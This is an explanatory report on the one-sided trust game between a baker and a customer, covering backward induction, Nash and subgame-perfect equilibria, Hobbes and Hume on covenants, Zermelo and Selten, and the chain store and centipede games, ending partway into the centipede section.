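# Backward induction and unenforced exchange: why game theory predicts that the seller gives nothing and the buyer pays nothing

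## The exchange and the terms needed to analyse it

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. Economists, philosophers and political scientists use it to study bargaining, war, voting and trade. One of its simplest problems is a trade in which one person hands something over and the other is then free to pay or not.

The computer scientist Ghislain Fourny (2018), in *On the Importance of Correlations in Rational Choice*, sets the problem in a bakery. Mary goes to Peter, the baker. Peter can give her a loaf or keep it. If he keeps it, the matter ends there. If he gives it, Mary stands in the shop with the loaf in her hands, and she can pay or walk off. Fourny puts a pair of numbers on each of the three possible endings, with Peter's number first:

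```
Peter
 ├── does not give ............... ( 0, 0)
 └── gives ── Mary
               ├── pays .......... ( 1, 1)
               └── does not pay .. (-1, 2)
```

Peter likes selling a loaf best, then having no dealings, then losing a loaf without being paid. Mary likes a free loaf best, then a loaf she pays for, then no loaf.

Standard game theory predicts that two rational people in this position end at (0,0), because Peter expects that Mary would not pay and so gives nothing. Both would prefer (1,1), and only their own choices prevent it.

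The same game has several names. *Perfect Prediction Equilibrium* (Fourny, Reiche and Dupuy, 2014) calls it the assurance game, and *Contingent free choice* (Fourny, 2019) calls it the promise game. Many economists call it a trust game, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* notes that different writers use that label for different things. This report uses "the baker's exchange" to avoid confusion.

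### Players, moves and plans

Peter and Mary are the *players*. A *node* is a point at which a player has to choose. The baker's exchange has two nodes. Peter chooses first, and Mary chooses only if he gives her the loaf. A *payoff* is the number a player gets at one of the endings. The game has *perfect information*, which means that players move one at a time and whoever moves knows every earlier move. Chess also has perfect information, but poker does not. Mary knows Peter's move because she can see whether she has the loaf.

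Osborne (2004), in *Extensive Games with Perfect Information*, defines a *strategy* as a rule that assigns an action to every point at which it would be the player's turn. Peter's two strategies are to give the loaf and not to give it. Mary's are to pay if he gives it and to keep her money if he gives it. She has a strategy even if Peter never gives her the loaf and she never acts. This is broader than the everyday meaning of the word, and Osborne agrees with readers who find the term a poor one. The definition has to include actions that may never be taken because Peter's decision depends on what Mary would do if he gave her the loaf. Osborne and Rubinstein (2023), in *Models in Microeconomic Theory*, suggest that the parts of a strategy that are never carried out can represent what the other player believes would happen.

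Two strategies each make four combinations.

| | Mary would pay | Mary would not pay |
|---|---|---|
| **Peter gives** | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
| **Peter does not give** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

The bottom row shows the same pair twice, since Mary's plan makes no difference to anyone if she gets no loaf.

A *Nash equilibrium*, named after the mathematician John Nash, is a set of strategies, one per player, in which no player can gain by changing only her own. The top left cell fails this test because Mary can raise her payoff from 1 to 2 by keeping her money. The top right fails because Peter would do better to keep his loaf. The bottom left fails because Peter would do better to give his loaf, since Mary would pay for it. Only the bottom right passes, because Peter would lose 1 by giving and Mary gets 0 whatever she plans. Both players would gain if they changed strategies together and moved to the top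 left, but a Nash equilibrium only rules out gains from one player changing alone.

Mary gets 0 under either plan, so her plan passes the equilibrium test whether or not she would really keep the money once she had the loaf. Checking what she would do then requires the idea of a *subgame*, which is a node together with everything that can follow it, treated as a game of its own. The baker's exchange has two subgames, the whole game and the smaller one that starts when Mary has the loaf. In the smaller one, she is the only player and only has to compare a payoff of 2 with a payoff of 1. The derivation of the prediction starts from this smaller game. The philosopher David Hume already reasoned this way about two farmers who could help each other with the harvest.

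A *Pareto improvement* is a change that makes at least one party better off and none worse off. Moving from (0,0) to (1,1) is a Pareto improvement, but moving from (0,0) to (−1,2) is not, because Peter loses. Moving between (1,1) and (−1,2) is not one in either direction, because either Peter or Mary loses. The theory predicts (0,0), which is the only one of the three endings from which Peter and Mary could both gain by moving to another.

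### How it differs from the prisoner's dilemma

In the familiar version of the prisoner's dilemma, two suspects in separate cells each decide whether to confess. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* also gives a version closer to the bakery example. Bill owns a blue cap but likes red better, and Rose owns a red cap but likes blue better. They would both most like to end up with two caps and least like to end up with none. Each must choose whether to hand over their cap or keep it, without seeing the other's choice. Whatever Rose does, Bill is better off keeping his cap, and the same is true for Rose. So both keep their caps, though both would have preferred to swap.

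The dilemma's four payoffs are called, from best to worst, the temptation (taking without giving), the reward (a completed exchange), the punishment (no exchange) and the sucker's payoff (giving without getting). Bill and Rose can each get any of the four. In the bakery, Mary can get any except the sucker's payoff, and Peter can get any except the temptation, because he has no way to cheat her. For this reason James (2001), in *The Trust Paradox*, describes such games as a one-sided variation of the dilemma.

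Mary also knows what Peter has done, whereas Bill and Rose each choose without knowing the other's choice. Whether moves are simultaneous in game theory depends on what the players know, not on when they act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* gives the example of two firms that fix their marketing plans months apart, each in ignorance of the other's plan. Their moves count as simultaneous. Likewise, if Peter posted a loaf on Monday and Mary posted the money on Thursday, before his parcel came, they would be in the same position as Bill and Rose.

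In standard theory, seeing Peter's move before making her own does not help Mary cooperate with him, even though she need not worry that he will let her down. The encyclopedia describes a version of the prisoners' story in which the second suspect watches the first decide, and both still confess.

The change of order does affect what the players need to know. Bill can choose by looking only at his own preferences, whatever sort of person Rose is. Peter also has to know how Mary ranks the endings and be confident that she will act on that ranking, because giving is his better move if she would pay and his worse move if she would not. Mary moves last, so she needs to know only her own preferences. Much of the later argument about the baker's exchange and longer games like it concerns what a player in Peter's position may assume.

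Peter's gift is an act of trust, whereas Mary's payment is better described as fair and at most shows that she deserved the trust, a distinction drawn for such games in general in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

The name "assurance game" can cause a different confusion, because many writers use it for the stag hunt. In that game, two hunters need each other to bring down a stag, and each wants to do his part provided the other does his. If they act in turn, the first hunter does his part because he foresees that the second will gain by joining in, and they get the stag. Mary's position differs only in that she does better by not doing her part once Peter has done his.

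### What the numbers stand for

In game theory, a player's payoffs represent everything she cares about, not just money. If Mary would feel guilty on the way home, or fears that someone will call the police, her payoff of 2 already includes the guilt and the fear, and she would still rather walk off. She need not be greedy or selfish, since she might want her coin for a starving neighbour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two saints, one devoted to the hungry children of Calcutta and the other to those of Bogota, whose dealings with an aid agency put them in a prisoner's dilemma.

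Suppose instead that Mary's guilt about not paying matters more to her than keeping the coin. Then her payoff for walking off is lower than her payoff for paying, say ½ against 1. She pays because she prefers to, and Peter gives because he expects her to pay. This removes the puzzle, but only by replacing the original game with a different one. The encyclopedia sharply criticises people who offer this as a solution, because altering the payoffs without saying so changes the subject.

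That seems logically right, and it means that honest customers, however many there are, do not by themselves refute the prediction, because a woman who pays for her bread may not have Mary's payoffs. Fourny points out that many people pay even when nobody would punish them for not paying. He counts this in favour of his own theory, in which Mary regards Peter's gift as something that would not have happened if she had been going to keep her money. His examples count against the standard prediction only if the people in them rank a free loaf above a loaf they pay for, all things considered.

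How anyone could find that out depends on what a payoff is. Many economists follow Paul Samuelson, who in 1938 recast utility as a technical term for whatever a person's behaviour suggests she consistently acts to bring about. On that view, a customer who regularly pays has shown that she prefers paying, and no observation of her could contradict the theory. Other theorists think preferences help explain what people do. On their view, the prediction can be false, but testing it requires evidence of what Mary wants besides her behaviour at the counter.

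Fourny's numbers are also *ordinal*, meaning that they give only the order in which a player ranks the endings. Mary's 0, 1 and 2 could as well be 0, 3 and 700. They do not mean that she likes a free loaf twice as much as one she pays for, and nobody can compare her 1 with Peter's. One advantage is that the exact price of bread does not matter, as long as it lies between the baker's cost and the loaf's value to the customer. Say the loaf costs Peter 1 to bake, is worth 2 to Mary and sells for 1.50. In money, the three endings are then worth (0,0), (½,½) and (−1,2), and both rankings are the same as before. Fourny and colleagues add only the requirement that there be no ties, because if Mary did not care whether she kept her coin, her payoffs would not determine what she does.

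Rankings are enough as long as Peter is sure what Mary will do. Once he is unsure, sizes matter, and calculations of that kind treat the payoffs as amounts, or *cardinal* numbers. Let *q* be the probability, in Peter's eyes, that Mary would pay. On average, giving brings him

*q* × 1 + (1 − *q*) × (−1) = 2*q* − 1,

and keeping the loaf brings him 0, so he should give if *q* is above one half. If an unpaid loaf set him back 9 instead of 1, his ranking of the endings would be unchanged, but he would now need *q* to be above nine tenths. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1944 how to construct numbers that can bear this sort of arithmetic.

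Fourny's figures can be read as exact dollar amounts if we treat the baker's exchange as the first two moves of a longer game, the centipede game that Osborne and Rubinstein describe. In that game, each player in turn either stops or gives up a dollar so that the other gains two. If the first player stops at once, both have 0. If he continues and the second player stops, they have −1 and 2. If she also continues and he then stops, they have 1 each. These are the payoffs of the three endings in the bakery.

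### What the tree leaves out

The game tree includes no courts or police. Peter and Mary trade only once, so he cannot punish her by refusing to sell her bread next week. Nobody watches the exchange and tells the neighbours. Mary also cannot commit herself to paying, either by leaving a deposit or by letting go of the coin at the same moment Peter lets go of the loaf. She can promise to pay, but game theorists call such a promise *cheap talk* because it does not change the payoffs she faces when she decides whether to keep it.

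Osborne makes the corresponding point about threats, with a tree of the same shape. A firm decides whether to enter a market, and the firm already there responds by starting a price war or accepting the newcomer. The established firm can threaten a price war to deter entry, but the threat is not credible, because once the newcomer is in, a price war would only hurt them both. Osborne adds that the newcomer would stay out if the established firm could commit in advance to fighting. Similarly, Mary would get her loaf if she could bind herself to pay.

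James sorts the remedies economists have proposed into four groups: changing what the players want, enforcing an explicit contract, relying on an implicit one, and having the players deal with each other repeatedly. All four replace the bare game with a different one.

Fourny acknowledges the objection that real bakeries have the law behind them, and answers that people often behave honestly even when they face no penalty. The game without courts or reputations is also worth studying because nobody can tell how much ordinary commerce depends on them without first working out what would happen in their absence. Some real dealings come close to this game. A man who has paid for a used car and is waiting for the seller to hand over the title is in Peter's position for a minute or two. So is the owner of a roadside restaurant who serves a stranger passing through.

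People have asked three questions about this game. The first is whether the prediction of no exchange follows from Peter and Mary's rationality alone, or also requires assumptions about what each thinks of the other. The second is whether the prediction holds for real people when money is at stake and nobody can make them pay. The third is whether a rational customer must keep her money once she has the bread, or could have good reason to pay even though she would rather not.

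## Reasoning back from the last move, from Hobbes to Selten (1651–1975)

The prediction that Peter keeps his loaf is older than game theory. Thomas Hobbes described the first mover's difficulty in 1651 and David Hume did so in 1740, and each proposed a remedy. Between 1913 and 1975, mathematicians and economists turned this kind of reasoning into a method that applies to any finite sequence of moves.

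### Hobbes and Hume

Hobbes imagined people living without a government. They can still make a *covenant*, an agreement in which someone is to perform later and the other party has to trust him until he does. But Hobbes (1651) wrote in *Of the First and Second Naturall Lawes, and of Contracts*, a chapter of *Leviathan*, that "he that performeth first, has no assurance the other will performe after". He reasoned that words are too weak to restrain people's ambition, avarice and anger, so a man who goes first only betrays himself to his enemy. If neither side has performed yet, any reasonable suspicion makes the covenant void.

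His remedy is a common power, a government strong enough to make people keep their agreements. Once it exists, whoever is to go first no longer has good reason to fear and must do his part. In the bakery, the penalty for walking off would be heavy enough to make Mary prefer to pay. Hobbes also considered weaker reasons for keeping an agreement. Some people keep their word out of pride in not needing to break it, but he thought them too rare to rely on, especially among those who pursue wealth, power or pleasure. Fear of God might help, so the most that two men without a government can do is have each other swear an oath.

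The next chapter, *Of Other Lawes of Nature*, is about the party who moves second. A character called the Foole holds that breaking a covenant is reasonable whenever it benefits the breaker. Hobbes replies for two cases, one where a power can compel performance and one where a party "has performed already", which is Mary's situation once she has the loaf. He argues that nobody can survive without allies where there is no government. A man who breaks his covenant shows that he thinks it reasonable to deceive those who help him, so others would take him in only by mistake. They may make that mistake, but he cannot plan on it, and a lucky result would not make a ruinous plan reasonable.

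This reply depends on the defaulter having allies who will learn what he did and whose help he will need. Mary has no such worry, because nobody is watching and her dealings with Peter end when she leaves the shop. The Foole's argument therefore holds in the bare game, and game theorists attribute the same reasoning to Mary. Hobbes himself thought reason favored performing, and feared that the second party would default out of passion. In the modern derivation, Mary is calm and walks off because she prefers to.

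The game tree does not show whether Mary has promised anything. If she has not, Hobbes would class the loaf as a gift, even if Peter hopes to get something for it. Hobbes has a separate law for gifts, the law of gratitude, which requires the receiver to give the giver no reasonable cause to regret his goodwill. He argues that people give only to benefit themselves, so if they expect to be disappointed, they will not begin to trust or help one another.

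*Of the obligation of promises*, a section of Hume's *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1740), gives a version with two farmers. The neighbour's corn is ripe today and the narrator's will be ripe tomorrow, so both would profit from working together on both days. But the narrator has no kindness for his neighbour and knows that his neighbour has none for him. He also knows that if he helped today, his neighbour would not return the help tomorrow. So he leaves his neighbour to work alone, his neighbour does the same to him, and both lose their harvests "for want of mutual confidence and security".

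The narrator uses backward induction over two moves. He first works out what his neighbour would do tomorrow, then uses the answer to decide what to do today. The story differs from the baker's exchange only in that the neighbour has a choice to make tomorrow even if he gets no help today, whereas Mary has no choice to make unless she gets a loaf.

Hume considered whether people could rely on gratitude for repayment and thought it a slender security. A man who helps for his own advantage weakens the other's sense of obligation and sets an example of selfishness. People also cannot always avoid the problem by trading on the spot, because a seller cannot immediately hand over a house twenty leagues away, or ten bushels of corn that nobody has yet measured out from a particular heap.

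Hume thought that moralists and politicians could not cure people of selfishness but could redirect it. If the farmers expect more harvests, the second will return the first one's help because he wants help again, from the same neighbour or from others. A promise strengthens this arrangement, because whoever makes one accepts that nobody will trust him again if he breaks it. Hume's remedy needs no government, but people must expect future dealings in which being trusted is useful. James classes Hobbes's remedy as enforcement of an explicit contract and Hume's as repeated dealings, so both replace the single, unenforced exchange with a different game.

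### From chess to a general method

Neither philosopher gave a procedure for analyzing games in general. Many textbooks credit backward induction to the German mathematician Ernst Zermelo, who spoke about chess at a congress in Cambridge in 1912 and published his paper the next year. Bonanno's (2015) textbook lists him first among the pioneers of game theory. But when Schwalbe and Walker (1997) translated the paper into English in *Zermelo and the Early History of Game Theory*, they found that Zermelo did not use backward induction.

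Zermelo asked what it means, in mathematical terms, for a chess player to be in a winning position, and how many moves the win can take. To answer the first question, he considered all the ways the game could continue from a given position. White can force a win within n moves if some set of these continuations includes a reply to every move Black might make, and every continuation in the set ends in a White win within n moves.

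On the second question, he claimed that a win never needs more moves than there are possible positions. He argued that a longer win would repeat some position, and that White could have played the first time as he did the second, saving the moves in between. The Hungarian mathematician Dénes König noticed a gap in this argument, because Black need not reply the same way both times. König and Zermelo each supplied a correct proof, and König published both in 1927. Shortly afterwards László Kalmár showed that, in a much wider class of games, a player who can force a win can do so without repeating a position.

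Most people now use "Zermelo's theorem" to mean that in chess either White can force a win, or Black can, or both can force at least a draw. This follows from what Zermelo claimed, but Larson (2008), in *Introduction to Zermerlo's 1913 and 1927b*, finds his argument for it incomplete. Zermelo assumed without proof that if White cannot guarantee surviving to a given move, then Black can force a win before it. The standard proof of this step works back from the last of the moves in question.

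Even with a complete proof, the chess theorem would not settle what happens in the bakery, because one chess player's win is the other's loss, whereas Peter and Mary can both gain. According to Schwalbe and Walker, the first proof by backward induction seems to be in von Neumann and Morgenstern's *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), and the American mathematician Harold Kuhn was the first to connect Zermelo with induction, in 1953. Kuhn also proved that every finite game with perfect information has a Nash equilibrium in which nobody leaves a choice to chance, however many players there are and whether or not their interests clash.

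Kuhn's result guarantees that at least one equilibrium exists. There may be others, and some of them depend on plans that a player would not want to carry out when the time came. The German economist Reinhard Selten excluded these in 1965, in a study of firms whose customers are slow to change supplier. He required the players' strategies to form a Nash equilibrium in every subgame as well as in the whole game, a condition now called *subgame perfection*. In 1975 he proposed a stricter condition, which assumes that players have a small chance of making a mistake whenever they move. In 1978 he published a longer game, the chain store paradox, in which he found the answer from backward induction hard to accept. He shared the 1994 Nobel prize in economics with John Nash and John Harsanyi.

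### The definition and the procedure

Osborne defines a subgame-perfect equilibrium as a set of strategies from which no player can gain, in any subgame, by switching to another strategy while the others keep to theirs. To write this in symbols, let *s*\* be the set of strategies and let *h* be any sequence of moves after which it is player *i*'s turn. Let *O*ₕ(*s*\*) be the ending that results if *h* has happened and everyone follows *s*\* from then on. The condition is

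*u*ᵢ(*O*ₕ(*s*\*)) ≥ *u*ᵢ(*O*ₕ(*r*ᵢ, *s*\*₋ᵢ))

for every player *i*, every such *h* and every other strategy *r*ᵢ that the player could use. The left side is her payoff if she keeps to her strategy after *h*, and the right side is her payoff if she uses *r*ᵢ while the others keep to theirs. A Nash equilibrium has to meet this condition only at the start of the game.

A Nash equilibrium can contain a bad choice only at points that the players do not reach, so the stricter condition makes a difference only there. If a player's strategy is her best reply to the others' strategies at the outset, and everyone plays as planned, she cannot find a better way to continue when her turn comes. A strategy that included that continuation would have been a better reply from the start.

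Backward induction finds the subgame-perfect equilibria as follows.

1. Find each point at which every available action ends the game. The player who moves there chooses the action that gives her the highest payoff.
2. Replace that point with the ending she has chosen.
3. Do the same with the shorter tree that results, and continue until the first player's first move has an answer.

Backward induction produces exactly one solution in a finite game with perfect information and no ties. A finite game has last choices to start from, and each offers a finite number of actions, so at least one action is best. Only one is best because no player has equal payoffs at two different endings. Replacing a last choice with the ending its best action leads to introduces no new payoffs, so the shorter tree has no ties either. Each round removes at least one choice, so the procedure eventually reaches the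 first move, having selected a single action at every node. Perfect information matters because a player who knows where she is in the tree can choose without guessing what has happened.

The argument fails if the game has no last move or a player has no best action. In Osborne's example, a player names any number below 1 and receives it as her payoff. She has no best choice because, whatever number she names, there is always a larger one below 1.

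### Solving the baker's exchange

The baker's exchange has a single last choice, which is Mary's. She has the loaf and compares 1 for paying with 2 for walking off, so she walks off. Replacing her choice with that ending leaves a tree with only Peter in it:

```
Peter
 ├── does not give ............... ( 0, 0)
 └── gives ....................... (-1, 2)
```

Peter would get −1 by giving his loaf, since Mary would not pay, and 0 by keeping it. The solution is therefore that Peter does not give and Mary would not pay if he did, so the game ends at (0,0).

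The table of strategies leads to the same answer. If Mary plans to pay, she gets 1 when Peter gives and 0 when he does not. If she plans to keep her money, she gets 2 and 0. The second plan is never worse for her and is sometimes better, so in the language of game theory it *weakly dominates* the first. Crossing out the dominated plan leaves one column:

| | Mary would not pay |
|---|---|
| **Peter gives** | −1, 2 |
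| **Peter does not give** | 0, 0 |

Peter again chooses the second row.

### Equilibria in which Mary might pay

So far, each player has followed a definite plan. Players can also leave a choice to chance, for example by tossing a coin, and game theorists call such a plan a *mixed strategy*. Allowing mixed strategies adds Nash equilibria to the baker's exchange, but no bread changes hands in any of them.

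To see this, let *p* be the probability that Peter gives and *q* the probability that Mary would pay if he did, and treat the payoffs as amounts. Mary's average payoff is

*p* × [*q* × 1 + (1 − *q*) × 2] = *p*(2 − *q*).

If *p* is above 0, this falls as *q* rises, so her best reply is never to pay. But if she never pays, Peter loses 1 by giving, so his best reply is never to give. This contradicts the assumption that *p* is above 0, so every Nash equilibrium has *p* = 0.

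When Peter never gives, Mary gets 0 whatever she plans, so she has no reason to change *q*, whatever its value. For an equilibrium, Peter must also have no reason to start giving. Giving brings him 2*q* − 1 on average, as before, so this holds when *q* is one half or less. The Nash equilibria are therefore all the cases in which Peter keeps his loaf and Mary would pay with a probability from 0 to one half.

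| Chance that Mary would pay | Peter's average payoff from giving | What Peter does | Nash equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −1 | keeps the loaf | yes, and subgame-perfect |
| 25% | −0.5 | keeps the loaf | yes |
| 50% | 0 | either | only if he keeps the loaf |
| 75% | 0.5 | gives the loaf | no, Mary would do better not to pay |
| 100% | 1 | gives the loaf | no, Mary would do better not to pay |

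Peter's threshold of 50% depends on the size of the payoffs. If the baker gains *G* from a paid loaf and loses *L* on an unpaid one, he gains on average by giving when *q* is above *L*/(*G* + *L*). For a loaf that costs 1 to bake and sells for 1.50, the threshold is two thirds. Changing the threshold makes the range of equilibria wider or narrower, but Peter gives nothing in any of them.

Subgame perfection removes every equilibrium in which Mary might pay and leaves only the one in which she certainly would not. The outcome is the same in all of them. This matters for the later disputes, because a critic who rejects Selten's condition but accepts Nash's must still conclude that Peter keeps his loaf.

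The extra equilibria also raise the question of how Peter could know what Mary would do. Osborne interprets a Nash equilibrium as a settled pattern in a large population, where people have learned from long experience what to expect. A baker who never gives first has no such experience, because he never sees whether a customer who has been given a loaf would pay. Osborne therefore supposes that people occasionally make mistakes or experiment. Bakers would then hand over a few loaves and learn how many customers pay. Those customers would actually have to choose whether to pay, and if they have Mary's preferences, they do better by walking off. The only settled pattern is then one in which none of them pays. On this interpretation, Peter does not need to know Mary's preferences or consider whether she is rational, because he has learned from other bakers' losses or his own.

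### A game in which subgame perfection changes the outcome

Osborne calls his example of the threatened price war the *entry game*. With the newcomer's payoffs first, the table is:

| | Established firm would accept | Established firm would fight |
|---|---|---|
| **Newcomer enters** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Newcomer stays out** | 1, 2 | 1, 2 |

There are two Nash equilibria in pure strategies. In one, the newcomer enters and the established firm accepts it. In the other, the newcomer stays out because the established firm would fight. The second is an equilibrium because, when the newcomer stays out, the established firm gets 2 whether or not it plans to fight.

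Backward induction allows only the first. Once the newcomer is in, the established firm gets 1 for accepting and 0 for fighting, so it accepts. The newcomer foresees this and enters, since it gets 2 by entering and 1 by staying out. Here subgame perfection changes who is in the market and moves the payoffs from (1,2) to (2,1).

Mixed strategies make the comparison with the bakery closer. If the newcomer expects a fight with probability *f*, it earns 2(1 − *f*) on average by entering, so it stays out when *f* is at least one half. The threat works if a fight is likely enough, just as Mary's promise would work if she were likely enough to pay. But the established firm never has to carry out a threat that works, because the newcomer stays out. Mary still has to decide whether to pay after her promise has got her the loaf. Since the players reach that decision, Nash's condition already rules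 out a plan to pay. The only promises it allows are too weak to persuade Peter, so removing them doesn't change the outcome.

A player can sometimes gain by giving up an option in advance. In a problem from Osborne, an army holds an island with a bridge back to its mainland. If an enemy attacks, the army would rather retreat than fight, so the enemy attacks. If the army burns the bridge first, it can only fight, and the enemy, which also wants to avoid a fight, doesn't attack. Hobbes's common power helps Mary in a similar way, by making sure she wouldn't gain from walking off.

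### If Mary does not care whether she pays

Suppose now that Mary values a free loaf and a loaf she pays for equally, at 1. Backward induction then does not determine whether she pays at the last move. The extended procedure that Osborne describes considers each of her best actions separately. Peter gives her the loaf if she would pay and keeps it if she would not. Both solutions are subgame-perfect, so when Mary is indifferent, the exchange is consistent with the theory but not required by it.

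Osborne discusses the same difficulty in a version of the entry game where the established firm is indifferent between fighting a challenger and accepting its entry. A challenger that had entered hundreds of times and always been accepted could reasonably expect acceptance again, but one playing for the first time would probably think entry risky.

In *New Approaches to Strategic Thinking in Dynamic Games*, the game theorist Mehmet Mars Seven (2026) proposes *cautious backward induction*, a set of rules for players who want to avoid such risks. A player judges each action by the worst ending that sensible later play could produce. In the bakery with a tie, giving the loaf away leaves Peter with −1 at worst, and keeping it gives him 0, so he keeps it.

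The restriction to sensible play keeps players from being too cautious. In one of Seven's examples, a player can take a payoff of 1 or let a second player choose between (2,2) and (−1,0). A player who feared every possible move would take the 1, but a cautious player in Seven's sense lets the second player choose, because the second player would get 0 instead of 2 by picking (−1,0).

Seven has three versions of the rule, which differ in what they count as sensible later play:

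- *Actionwise caution* allows any later action that belongs to at least one ordinary backward-induction solution, even if a sequence of such actions mixes different solutions.
- *Recursive caution* also allows later actions that the cautious rule itself recommends.
- *Recursive-consistent caution* allows only the actions that later players would choose if they followed the same rule.

They agree about the bakery, but can disagree in longer games. In a four-move example, players A and B take turns to stop or pass, with A's payoff first:

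```
A stops ......................... (2.5, 0)
A passes, then B stops .......... (3, 2)
B passes, then A stops .......... (2, 1)
A passes, then B stops .......... (0, 3)
B passes ........................ (3, 3)
```

B gets 3 at the last move whether he stops or passes. If he would stop, A would stop at the third move to avoid ending with 0, and B would stop at the second to get 2 instead of 1. If he would pass, both players would pass throughout. In both cases A gets 3 by passing at the start, so she passes under ordinary backward induction.

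Under actionwise or recursive caution, A stops and takes 2.5, because the players might pass as in the second solution and B might then stop as in the first, leaving her with 0. Under recursive-consistent caution, she passes, because a cautious B would stop at the second move and she would get 3. Seven proves that recursive-consistent caution always selects from the ordinary solutions, while the example shows that the other two versions do not always do so. Those two differ from each other if B has an extra move at the beginning, with a payoff of 0.5 for stopping. Under recursive caution he stops, because he fears that a cautious A would stop next and leave him with 0. Under actionwise caution he passes, because A does not stop next in any ordinary solution.

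Applied to Peter, these rules turn an open question into a prediction of no exchange, which then depends on his caution as well as on rationality. If he had good evidence that nine in ten indifferent customers pay, giving would bring him 0.8 on average, and following the rule would leave him worse off.

### Two assumptions about earlier moves

When Mary compares 2 with 1, she has the loaf in both cases. She assumes Peter would have given it to her whatever she now chooses. This assumption is *counterfactual independence*, and the derivation uses it from the first step. The formal definition expresses it by using the same history *h* on both sides of the inequality, so a player who considers another strategy holds fixed everything that has already happened.

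The assumption concerns what Peter would have done if Mary had been going to choose differently. It seems obvious because she cannot undo the gift by walking off, but the fact that she has the loaf does not tell us what he would have done in that case. Suppose Peter judges his customers perfectly and gives loaves only to those who will pay. Then if Mary were going to keep her money, she would not have received a loaf. If she takes this into account, she compares a payoff of 1 for a loaf she pays for with 0 for no loaf, and she pays. Fourny bases his theory on this kind of comparison. Anyone who accepts the standard derivation must say it is the wrong comparison for Mary to make.

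Games with three or more moves need a further assumption. Suppose that after Mary pays, Peter can add a bun that costs him 1 and is worth 2 to her:

```
Peter
 ├── does not give ............... ( 0, 0)
 └── gives ── Mary
               ├── does not pay .. (-1, 2)
               └── pays ── Peter
                            ├── no bun ... (1, 1)
                            └── bun ...... (0, 3)
```

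At the last move, Peter keeps the bun, since 1 is better than 0. Mary foresees that paying would bring her 1, so she does not pay, and Peter foresees that and gives nothing. But Mary chooses whether to pay only once she has the loaf, and she can have it only if Peter has already done what the theory says he would not do. She might conclude that he is generous, or that he does not reason as the theory supposes. If she then thought he was more than 50% likely to give her the bun, paying would bring her more than 2 on average and she would pay.

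Backward induction excludes this. It requires Mary to go on expecting no bun, however surprising the gift was, a requirement called *epistemic independence*. As Seven describes it, the method treats each point the players reach as a separate problem and ignores the path to it. Selten's 1975 model of mistakes offers one justification. If Peter gave the loaf by a slip, and slips at different moves are unconnected, Mary can infer nothing from the gift about what he will do with the bun. Another justification is available if Mary already knows from many earlier dealings what bakers do at that point. Neither applies if she has never been in this position before and can see that Peter gave her the loaf on purpose.

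The two-move exchange avoids the problem because Peter chooses before anything surprising can have happened, and Mary, who chooses last, doesn't have to predict anyone's behaviour.

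## Repeated exchange, instalments and reputation (1978–1995)

Hume thought his farmers would help each other if they could look forward to more harvests. Peter and Mary could likewise trade every day, and a customer who walked off with one loaf would then risk losing all the later ones. But if both know which day will be the last, backward induction gives the same result for a thousand days of trade as for one.

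### The two-loaf exchange

Suppose Mary wants one loaf today and another tomorrow, and dealings end as soon as Peter refuses to give or Mary fails to pay. Adding up the payoffs of the two days gives five possible endings:

```
Peter
 ├── does not give ..................... ( 0, 0)
 └── gives ── Mary
               ├── does not pay ........ (-1, 2)
               └── pays ── Peter
                            ├── does not give ........ (1, 1)
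                            └── gives ── Mary

├── does not pay ... (0, 3)

└── pays ........... (2, 2)
```

Once Mary has the second loaf, she gets 3 by keeping her money and 2 by paying, so she keeps it. Peter would therefore end with 0 if he gave her the second loaf and 1 if he did not, so he does not give it. Mary thus knows that paying for the first loaf will not get her a second. She gets 2 by keeping her money and 1 by paying, so she does not pay. Peter foresees this and gives her nothing. Both end with 0, although each would have had 2 if they had completed both exchanges.

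Her only reason to pay on the first day would be to get a loaf on the second, and Peter will not give her that loaf whatever she does. Adding a third day changes nothing, because the second day then has the same problem the first had. With a hundred loaves, each of them misses out on 100.

The rule that dealings end at the first default only makes the game tree smaller. If Peter could go on serving a customer who had cheated him, both would still face the same choices and payoffs on the last day, whatever had happened earlier. Neither could then reward or punish the other's earlier conduct, so neither could do so the day before.

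### The chain store paradox

Selten's *The Chain Store Paradox* (1974, published in a journal in 1978) repeats the entry game, with its threatened price war, in one market after another. Trockel's *The Chain-Store Paradox Revisited* (1986) describes the full game. A chain store has a branch in each of 20 towns, and each town has one possible competitor. The competitors decide in turn whether to enter, and everyone sees what has happened in the earlier towns. The store wants to maximize its total profit across all 20 towns.

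| In each town | Competitor gets | Chain store gets |
|---|---|---|
| Competitor stays out | 1 | 5 |
| Competitor enters, store accepts | 2 | 2 |
| Competitor enters, store starts a price war | 0 | 0 |

In the twentieth town the store has no later competitors to deter, so it would accept entry. The competitor foresees this and enters. A price war in the nineteenth town could not keep the twentieth competitor out, so the store accepts entry there too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier town, so all 20 competitors enter and the store earns 40.

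The store might do better by fighting. In Trockel's example, it starts a price war against each of the first seven competitors and earns nothing from them. If this frightens the next nine into staying out, it earns 45 from those nine towns alone. Selten called the "disturbing disagreement" between plausible play and game-theoretic reasoning a paradox. He found no mistake in the induction, but concluded that a theory of human behaviour has to allow for limited rationality. He proposed that people reach decisions on three levels: routine, imagination and reasoning. Someone could then agree with the induction argument and still act on a decision from another level.

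The chain store is in the position Mary would be in if she went to a different baker every day. Both move second against a series of people who each move once. But the store wants potential competitors to fear it, while Mary wants the bakers to trust her. Her problem is harder because she has to pay for every loaf to keep her reputation, whereas a threat that works costs the store nothing, since no competitor enters the market.

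Trockel's own solution does not carry over to Mary for a related reason. He points out that the store could settle its response before it knows whether the competitor will enter, since the response matters only if the competitor does. If the game tree is drawn that way, the competitor has to choose without knowing what the store has decided. Staying out for fear of a price war then passes a test much like subgame perfection, and over 20 towns the store can use its record to make that fear reasonable. This works because the game in a single town already has a Nash equilibrium in which the competitor stays out, whereas the bakery game has none in which Mary gets a loaf. However the tree is drawn, she gains nothing by paying on the last day that a baker might give.

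### The centipede game

Rosenthal (1981) introduced the centipede game in *Games of Perfect Information, Predatory Pricing and the Chain-Store Paradox*. The two-loaf exchange is a short version of it. In Rosenthal's game, passing instead of stopping lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 3. Both players get 0 if the first player stops at once and 10 if nobody ever stops. In the two-loaf exchange, giving a loaf or paying for one is a pass, which lowers the player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 2.

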